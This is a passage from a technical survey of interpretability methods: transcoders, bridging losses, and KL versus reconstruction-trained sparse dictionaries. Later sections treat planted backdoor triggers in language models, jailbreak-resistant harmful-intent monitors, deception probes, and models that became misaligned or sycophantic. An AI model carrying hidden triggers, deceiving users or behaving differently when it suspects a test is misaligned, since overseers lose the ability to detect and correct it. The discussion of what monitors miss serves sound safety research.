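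When transcoders replace several MLPs, each one can take its input from the original model or the modified one. In the *clean-input* protocol, each encoder receives the original model's activation. In the *error-propagating* protocol, it receives the modified residual stream, including the errors of earlier transcoders, which is how a replacement model normally runs. The *single-layer* protocol replaces only one MLP at a time. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders under each protocol and tested them under all three. A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly would perform equally well under all three protocols.

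The increases in cross-entropy loss for per-layer transcoders, in nats, were:

| Training protocol | Tested under the same protocol | Tested under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted at once) |

With an increase of 3 nats, the probability of the correct next token typically falls by a factor of 20. The cross-layer transcoders, trained under the first two protocols, were similarly fragile.

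The transcoders trained with error propagation give the clearest evidence. The original MLPs work on clean activations, so a faithful copy should do at least as well on those as on activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. Instead, the loss rose several times as much on clean activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each transcoder had learned its MLP's computation together with a correction for the errors of the transcoders before it. When those errors are absent, the correction makes the transcoder's output less accurate.

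Unfamiliar inputs may explain at least part of the clean-input transcoders' failure. They were never trained on modified activations, and any approximation may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. But the single-layer transcoders weren't trained on modified activations either, and the loss rose by less than 1 nat when all four were in place. The likely difference is that the clean-input transcoders were trained together. Their training loss depended only on their combined effect on the output, so the computation could be divided among them in ways that it isn't among the original MLPs.

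Changing the protocol is also a better test for different pathways than the squared error Braun and colleagues measured at later layers, because it shows the effect on the output. A component that no later layer uses would not change the output under any protocol.

VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols. Clean-input transcoders with 16 active latents did better under their own protocol, at 0.23 to VPD's 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the difference as a tradeoff for faithfulness. But the test conditions resembled VPD's training, which already removes random subsets of pieces from random parts of the network. VPD also breaks down under harsher conditions. When an optimizer took 20 steps to choose which supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, the KL divergence was 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps it was 25.

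The protocol experiment covers only transcoders trained on KL, so it doesn't show how much adding a squared-error term would help. The researchers did compare how well decoder directions matched between random seeds under each loss. For per-layer transcoders, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 with squared error and 0.44 with KL. For cross-layer transcoders, it was 0.61 with squared error and 0.35 with KL. Transcoders trained on KL are therefore unstable across seeds, as end-to-end dictionaries are on GPT-2 small. VPD, which also trains on the output, scored about 0.5. Its developers are unsure how much such scores matter, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

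### Bridging losses

Training transcoders in combination with the original layers is one way to stop them from depending on one another. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, which studies how training a language model to reason at length changes its MLPs. They kept the MLPs from before that training and added a transcoder beside each one to supply the difference. They took everything else from the reasoning model and trained the transcoders so that the combined model would reproduce the reasoning model's output.

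Their loss has a sparsity penalty and four terms for accuracy. Two of these are the familiar KL divergence of the output and a squared error on the residual stream at every layer, divided by the activation's squared length. The other two are *bridging losses*, which start in one model and finish in the other. For a switch after layer $\ell$, they are

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; M_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; \hat{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$$

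Here $y$ is the reasoning model's original output, $h_\ell$ is its activation after layer $\ell$, and $M_{>\ell}$ is the rest of its layers. Hats mark the replacement model's equivalents. A model with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible mixtures of original and replacement layers, far too many to train on, so Hu and colleagues pick one switching point at random at each training step.

Each term makes a different shortcut costly:

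| Term | Shortcut it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Output KL | Copying activations closely but missing small components that the output depends on |
| Squared error at every layer | Reaching the right output through different internal activations |
| Bridge from replacement to original | Early errors that only later transcoders know how to correct |
| Bridge from original to replacement | Later transcoders that work only when earlier ones have made their usual errors |

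The last two rows describe behaviors that Bushnaq and colleagues found in transcoders trained with error propagation. The model's original layers have not learned any special corrections, and there are no errors to correct in the original activations.

Hu and colleagues tested the results by replacing only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than with every layer replaced, and it fell steadily as they replaced fewer layers. Transcoders that depended on one another's errors would have done worse when used without the others. The bridging losses directly train for a switch from one model to the other, but not for replacing a single layer in the middle, so the single-layer test provides more independent evidence.

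They also trained a version without the bridging losses, keeping the output KL and squared error losses. Its squared error stayed very low at each layer, but the KL divergence rose when they replaced only some of the layers, and rose most when they replaced the last few. Penalizing squared error and output KL was therefore not enough to make the layers fully interchangeable. This fits the theory of small errors, in which an error's direction matters as well as its length.

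On a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the sparsest version averaged 0.1 active latents per token, and its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 13.6% of the time. The rate was 28.5% without transcoders and 9.2% with 10 active latents, close to the 8.5% that Hu and colleagues reached by retraining the MLPs directly. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the replacement models nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy on benchmarks that take thousands of tokens per answer. The smaller replacement models were less reliable. With 1.4 active latents, the 7-billion-parameter version became repetitive in 8.3% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for the original.

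An intervention on the original model gives further evidence that the latents describe real changes. Hu and colleagues identified about 5,600 latents, 2.5% of the total, that seemed to make the model hesitate and write "Wait". Removing them from the replacement model cut its use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per thousand tokens and roughly halved its response length. Suppressing the same latents' effects in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, but reduced accuracy slightly more than in the replacement model.

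The bridging and output losses roughly tripled the computation needed for training. It's unclear how well the method would work for ordinary transcoders, because the old MLPs still did most of the computation here, and modeling a difference takes far fewer latents than modeling a whole MLP. Nobody seems to have replaced complete MLPs with transcoders trained with bridging losses and tested them under the three protocols.

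### Comparing slopes

Swapping layers tests a transcoder on a few kinds of changed input. A more general check is to compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to any small change. At $x = 1$, the functions $x^2$ and $x$ both equal 1, but their slopes are 2 and 1, so they respond differently when $x$ changes. An MLP's slopes form a Jacobian, like the one from activations to logits in the theory of small errors. In a note on faithfulness, Olah (2025) raised the possibility that matching Jacobians might help transcoders learn the right mechanism.

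Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well existing transcoders do. At a given token, each active latent contributes its decoder direction times its encoder direction to the transcoder's Jacobian. They treat the two Jacobians as long vectors and take the cosine similarity:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{transcoder}}\rangle}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|\;\|J_{\text{transcoder}}\|}$$

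At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the alignment was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from latents that each closely resembled a single MLP neuron in both input and output. These latents alone reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05. The neuron-like latents were a minority of the dictionary but fired often, accounting for about half or more of all latent activity in late layers across 13 public transcoders.

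A low alignment is weaker evidence against a transcoder than it seems. The MLP's Jacobian includes contributions from thousands of neurons, while a sparse dictionary can use only a few latents at a time. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons gives an alignment at least as high as the transcoder's, but these neurons are also only a partial copy of the MLP. The measure also weights every input direction equally, including directions along which real activations hardly vary, so a transcoder could respond correctly to realistic changes and still score badly.

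Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP with its most active neurons. Alone, these neurons did badly on both squared error and KL divergence. After the researchers trained a linear map to adjust the neurons' combined output, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, though the squared error remained much higher. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

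The inference fits the theory, but the comparison changes two things at once. The loss for the linear map included KL divergence, so training on behavior may explain some of the neurons' advantage. A similar map might also help transcoders, as Karvonen's linear adapters helped ordinary dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski also did not measure the Jacobian alignment of transcoders trained purely on output KL. It is probably low, given how those transcoders fail under a changed protocol.

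The latents that don't resemble neurons can still detect real properties of the text. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, testing 1,500 phrases from web text. The transcoder latent they selected for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Such latents may help identify what a model's activations contain even when they don't accurately reflect what the MLP computes.

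## Safety-relevant features that seldom change the output

A transcoder latent that tracks a particular phrase can help a researcher even if the layer the transcoder replaces computes something else, because the latent still shows what the activations contain. People who check models for hidden behavior often need this information to find a secret trigger before anyone uses it, or to notice that a model has recognized a request as harmful even when it complies. The features involved may be causally quiet, meaning that they are present in the activations but removing them barely changes the output on the text examined. A dictionary trained to preserve behavior could well lose these features, though that should depend on why they are quiet.

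### Four ways to be quiet

Some features are *unused*, meaning that a classifier can read them from the activations but no later layer depends on them. Squared error rewards a dictionary for keeping an unused feature in proportion to the feature's squared size. Pure KL gives no such reward, so the sparsity penalty should remove the feature. The residual stream carries the feature forward, so under e2e+downstream training, losing it causes an error at each later layer. That should protect large unused features, but the protection can fail, as it did for the direction that such a dictionary dropped at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Squared error at the dictionary's own layer protects these features more directly, although they still have to compete with influential features for latents.

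Other features are *triggered*, meaning that they strongly affect the output but only on rare inputs. Every objective averages its loss over the training text, so how often the trigger appears there matters as much as its effect on the output.

A *backed-up* feature has a second copy that later layers use if the first is missing. Removing either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, so pure KL does not penalize a dictionary for omitting one, and two training runs might keep different ones. An auditor who found one copy and disabled it in the real model would leave the other working. Squared error penalizes the loss of each copy. If the copies always occur together, a single latent may write both, because this incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two latents. The auditor could then remove both at once.

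*Delayed* features affect only later text or actions. KL training counts such an effect only if it comes within the same training passage, and Braun and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens. A model's recognition that it is being tested could be a delayed feature if it stays in the activations for thousands of tokens before it affects a decision. Training also runs on fixed text, so the model never acts on its own predictions. Suppose a feature raises the chance that an agent begins a command to delete a file from 1% to 2%. Removing the feature would halve that chance, but the KL divergence would be only 0.004 nats on that token, or 0.000004 nats averaged over a 1,024-token passage.

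| Kind of feature | MSE | Pure KL | E2e+downstream | KL plus same-layer MSE | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | Keeps it if large and common | Drops it | Keeps it if large at later layers | Keeps it if large, with more competition | GPT-2 small |
| Triggered | Needs many occurrences | Needs fewer if the effect is drastic | Close to pure KL | Weighs size and effect | Planted triggers, for MSE only |
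| Backed up | Keeps both copies if large | May keep either copy | Keeps both if large | Keeps both if large | None |
| Delayed | Keeps it if large | Keeps it if the effect comes within the passage | Keeps it for either reason | Keeps it for either reason | None |

The entries in the middle four columns are predictions based on the terms in each loss. Even for unused features, the evidence from GPT-2 small covers only a few groups of latents and one direction.

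### What a rare trigger is worth

Suppose a trigger feature occurs on one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, enough to make the token the model would otherwise have predicted about 150 times less likely. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. Losing a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens and raises the loss by 0.01 nats each time adds 0.0001 nats to the average, 20 times as much. If the dictionary has one latent left, KL training should use it for the common feature, even though losing that feature hardly changes the output on any single token.

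Squared error makes the gap much wider. If the two features are equally large when present, the common one adds 10,000 times as much to the average squared error because it occurs 10,000 times as often. The trigger feature would have to be 100 times as large to contribute equally to the error. KL should therefore be the better objective for a rare feature with a drastic effect, the reverse of the prediction for unused features.

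This advantage depends on the trigger appearing in the dictionary's training text. Karvonen's proposed short fine-tune applies the KL term to 25 million tokens, which would include this trigger about 25 times. A run that used the KL term for all 500 million tokens would include it about 500 times. A secret password would probably not appear at all, in which case neither objective would directly train the dictionary to represent it.

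### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of rarity on reconstruction training in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they ran a short prompt that named it, had Claude describe the five most active latents, and asked a human rater whether any description picked out that concept.

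Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept had an even chance at a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

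By this rule, a dictionary needs about a million live latents to have an even chance of including one for a trigger that occurs on one token in a million. The GPT-2 small dictionaries of Braun and colleagues had between 15,000 and 41,000, which is too few by a factor of 24 to 67. The rule comes from single-word concepts in one model and may not carry over exactly, but it could be off by a large factor and these dictionaries would still be too small.

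A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude could list all of them. They point out that several latents can specify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. A reconstruction could preserve a trigger in the same way, but someone reading the latents one at a time would not find it.

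The experiment can't separate how often a concept appears in Claude's training text from how often it appears in the dictionaries' training text, because the two texts closely resembled each other. These frequencies may be very different for a planted trigger, since an attacker can show the model the trigger thousands of times while the text an auditor uses to train a dictionary never contains it.

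### Dictionaries trained on models with planted triggers

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) varied the dictionary's training text and kept the model fixed. It used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted two harmless triggers. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. The study trained reconstruction dictionaries on text in which none, about 0.02% or about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. The main runs used 4 billion tokens.

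For each dictionary, they looked for the latent that best distinguished the end of a trigger from ordinary text and from plain requests for translation. The table gives the latents' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the 8-billion-parameter model, across runs with the same type of encoder but different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and positions within the layer:

| Trigger and layer | Best F1, triggers in 0.02% | Best F1, triggers in 1% | Median F1, 0.02% | Median F1, 1% |
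|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.324 | 1.000 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 1.000 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.296 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| German, layer 26 | 0.266 | 0.743 | 0.097 | 0.106 |

At layer 15, a typical dictionary learned a perfect detector when triggers were common in its training text and a much worse one when they were rare. At layer 26, more triggers improved the best runs but not the typical run. The model already responded reliably to the triggers in every case, so the improvement came from the dictionary's training text.

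The dictionaries trained without triggers are closest to a real audit, where nobody knows the trigger phrase. Some of their latents still detected the triggers well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at layer 15. Turning up a single residual-stream latent could also switch the output on ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time, or to German 93%. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions and changed nothing else, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did.

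An auditor with such a dictionary would have latents for French and German but little of the connection between the triggers and the languages. The auditor would not see this problem in the usual scores, which are computed on text without the triggers. But two dictionaries trained without the triggers at layer 26 did preserve the switch, 75% of the time for French and 92% for German. Sparsity may explain part of the difference. Some of the study's most successful dictionaries used one active latent per token, and a dictionary that sparse has little room for a behavior outside its training text.

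Training on KL may not help when the trigger is missing from the text, and it could make things worse. Earlier work on the French trigger found that its signal passes through the middle layers in a subspace that ordinary language probes miss. If activations on normal text vary along those directions without affecting the output, training on squared error would preserve variation that training on KL alone would not.

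The experiments also show that a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the response. One latent in the attention sublayer at layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly, but steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the detecting latents did not stop the switch. Removing selected latents from the residual stream, however, reduced French responses from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to zero. The attention latent would therefore be excellent for monitoring but useless for control. If removing it has little effect because the output depends little on it, KL training would put little pressure on the dictionary to keep it.

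A planted behavior can also activate a latent in a dictionary that wasn't trained on that behavior. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a public Gemma Scope dictionary to compare clean and poisoned versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT on inputs with and without a trigger. One latent's average activation was 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger and 0.4 or 0.5 in the other three combinations. An auditor who tested the model only on inputs without the trigger would have no reason to examine that latent.

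How isolated such latents are depends on the attack. Some attacks give the poisoned training examples false labels, while others add the trigger only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants. Of the 60 latents with the largest effects in each attack, 27 to 35 were nearly inactive without the trigger in false-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in correct-label attacks, which relied more on latents that also respond to ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues held suspicious latents at normal values, which reduced the success rate to at most 10.8% in most false-label attacks and at most 15.4% in most correct-label attacks. Finding those latents required both the trigger and a clean copy of the model.

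No published study seems to have trained one dictionary on squared error and another on output KL for the same model with a planted hidden behavior. Adding this comparison to the Gaperon experiments would take only one more set of runs, trained on KL with the same encoder, sparsity and three text mixtures. Researchers could then measure how often the trigger still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The theory predicts that KL training will do better if the text contains triggers, but not reliably otherwise.

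### What reconstruction loses for a monitor

Reconstruction training can also lose information about a common property. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested whether dictionaries could help detect harmful requests. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused, so the label stays "harmful" even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) succeeds. A monitor most needs to detect harmful intent in these cases, where the intent doesn't change the model's response.

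The researchers fitted linear probes to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT using four jailbreaks, then tested them on new datasets and two new jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on the original activations had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts.

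On a test that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, probes fitted to the dictionary's reconstructions scored lower than probes fitted to the original activations, by 0.048 with the Gemma Scope dictionary and 0.039 with one fine-tuned on chat data. With the Gemma Scope dictionary, the probe ranked about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the original activations. On new prompts similar to the training data, the drop was only about 0.002, so a test limited to those prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss.

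Probes that used only a few latents did worse. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training examples, and a probe on about twenty could fit them but was clearly weaker on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team reduced its research on sparse autoencoders.

Marks, a lead researcher on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objects that probes on a few latents are a poor test of a dictionary, because harmful intent might depend on many concepts at once and even a perfect decomposition might not give those probes an advantage on unfamiliar data. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to probes on the reconstruction, which can use every latent. The results from those probes show that something useful to the original probe was missing from the reconstruction or harder to read there, but they don't show whether the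 model uses it.

For deception, the loss seems smaller. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on the activations of Gemma-2-27B with probes on a dictionary's latents at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The probes on the latents scored the same or slightly lower on most datasets, but higher on some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. All of these results come from reconstruction-trained dictionaries or from public ones, which are normally trained that way, so they don't directly measure how much more a KL-trained dictionary would lose.

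### Training a dictionary to preserve readouts

If monitors need information that a probe can read, a dictionary could be trained directly to preserve it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, by Aniket Deshpande, does this without using the model's output. It builds on the result, described earlier, that dictionaries with equal squared error and equal L0 can preserve different readouts.

The method puts the activations for $n$ tokens in the rows of a matrix $X$. A readout tries to predict a target $y$, which is any list of one number per token, such as 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. Ridge regression fits the best linear readout while penalizing large weights. Its predictions are $K_X y$, where

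$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting a second readout to the reconstruction $\hat{X}$ gives the predictions $K_{\hat{X}}\,y$. The distortion for that target is the squared difference between the two:

$$d(y) = \|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\|_2^2$$

The training loss adds the average distortion over random targets to the squared error and the sparsity constraint. The squared-error term is still needed because rotating all the activations would leave every $K_X y$ unchanged. A newly fitted probe would work just as well after the rotation, but the model's later layers could not use the rotated activations.

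Readout distortion gives smaller directions more relative weight than squared error does. In a simplified case that limits only the number of directions, dropping a direction with total variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error and $(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n\lambda))^2$ to the readout distortion. If $n\lambda = 1$, dropping a direction with variance 9 increases squared error by 9 and readout distortion by 0.81, while dropping one with variance 1 increases them by 1 and 0.25. The larger direction is still kept first, but a researcher can change that by giving more weight to particular targets. With four times the weight, dropping the smaller direction adds 1.00 to the readout distortion, more than the 0.81 from dropping the larger one.

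Deshpande tested this weighting on artificial data with small features in a chosen subspace. It reduced the distortion of new readouts within that subspace by about 25% compared with ordinary training, with no observed increase in squared error. A safety team could in principle protect known concerns the same way, but would have to name them in advance.

The experiments on real models gave every target equal weight. Three pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2 small each had 16,384 latents, about 32 of them active per token, and trained on 100 million tokens. Each pair started from the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. A smaller experiment used one pair for Pythia-160M:

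| Measure | Change relative to ordinary reconstruction training |
|---|---|
| Readout distortion, GPT-2 small | 10.6 to 11.4% lower |
| Squared error, GPT-2 small | 0.1 to 0.3% lower |
| Output KL on web text, GPT-2 small | 1.0 to 2.6% lower |
| Accuracy at identifying names, GPT-2 small | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |
| AUROC of probes on five latents, Pythia-160M | 0.004 lower |

Readout distortion was clearly lower for 67 to 69% of the random targets, clearly higher for 9 to 10%, and not clearly different for the rest. The probes on five latents show that making information easier to read from the whole reconstruction does not concentrate it in a few latents.

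In the test with names, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The original GPT-2 small chose the right name in 99.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in all three pairs even though output KL on web text was no worse. A low average KL can therefore hide damage to a particular ability, and preserving readouts on average does not prevent it. Averaging would also hide damage to a rare safety behavior.

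Readout training takes little compute because it doesn't run the model's later layers. It made each dictionary update about 21% slower, not counting the time spent producing the activations. It should preserve unused features better than pure KL training does, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare features, because a feature that never occurs in the training text has no effect on any readout there. Nobody seems to have tested whether these dictionaries preserve readouts for deception or harmful intent.

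### Information about the text and information about the model

Features that the model doesn't use can still be useful to a monitor. If the activations show that a user wants help with an attack, the monitor can stop the conversation whether or not the model uses that information. Discarding the information because it doesn't affect the output would make the monitor worse.

A readable property may reflect the text more than the model. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined latents that separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. It separated the prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The latent revealed a flaw in the data, which the researchers then fixed, but not how the model handles harm. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives another reason for caution, since it found that partly random dictionaries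 also did well at detecting labeled concepts.

The risk is greater with claims about a model's intentions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. They warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a deception latent might fire because the model is reading about deception in a spy novel.

A model's concept can also differ from that of the people who label the data. A reader of the DeepMind post imagined a model whose notion of harm correlates at 0.98 with the human one. A dictionary that found the model's notion would score worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though the dictionary described the model better. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classify the prompt.

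Whether a safety-relevant feature needs to affect the output depends on how it is used. A feature used to block harmful requests only needs to carry accurate information about the text. To show that a model is planning to deceive its user, a researcher needs evidence that the feature influences what the model does, at least under some conditions. A dictionary trained to preserve behavior is more attractive for the second use, but it may omit a feature that has not yet influenced the model's behavior.

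### Monitoring known properties and discovering unknown ones

When researchers already know what to look for and have labeled examples, they usually don't need a dictionary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding dictionary-based probes to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement. They also found that simple methods could match dictionaries at finding flaws in datasets. A probe on the original activations avoids the choice between training objectives because it doesn't use a dictionary, which could discard information.

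Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such negative results concern concepts that someone specifies in advance, and that dictionaries are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to specify. A probe can't do this because it needs labels for a particular property. On this view, the reason to keep features that seldom change the output is that people may find some they did not expect.

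In an intermediate case, someone suspects a problem but can't collect labels for it. Marks gives the example of a model that might report either its own beliefs or those of the people it is talking to. Both behaviors produce the same answers whenever the people are right, so ordinary data may not distinguish them. A dictionary could help by offering separate latents for a person to inspect. Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. Another participant in the discussion did not expect such cases to arise in practice if people worked as seriously on making the data as they would on interpretability.

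When a model has already misbehaved, the most useful latents are the ones that influenced it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two ways of finding them. One ranks latents by how much their activations differ between a misaligned model and an aligned one. The other, attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular response:

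$$\delta_i = -(g^\top d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a})^\top d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the response. The product is large if the latent's direction is unusually strong and makes the response more likely. Subtracting the value for a good response to the same prompt leaves the part specific to the bad response.

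The researchers first applied this method to a model that had learned to give false health information and become misaligned more generally. They used 35 pairs of good and bad responses to find the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. Compared with the 100 latents with the largest activation differences, more of these could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was greater. The same was true for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. One latent, which they call "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both cases and had the strongest steering effect on both behaviors.

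Attribution finds influential latents efficiently, but it needs examples of the bad behavior, so it can't find the cause of a behavior that has never appeared. It can also miss a feature that has backups, because the gradient is close to zero when the response is already nearly certain and removing one copy would change little. Comparing activations doesn't have this limitation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" latent that controls misalignment and helps predict which models will show it. This method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison.

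Finding an objective that someone has hidden in a model should be the best use for a dictionary with many features that seldom change the output. Marks and colleagues had auditors look for an objective planted in a model. Techniques based on sparse autoencoders at first seemed to be the best available, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well, which made the auditors' success weaker evidence that they needed a dictionary. An auditor without access to the training data could not use that search.
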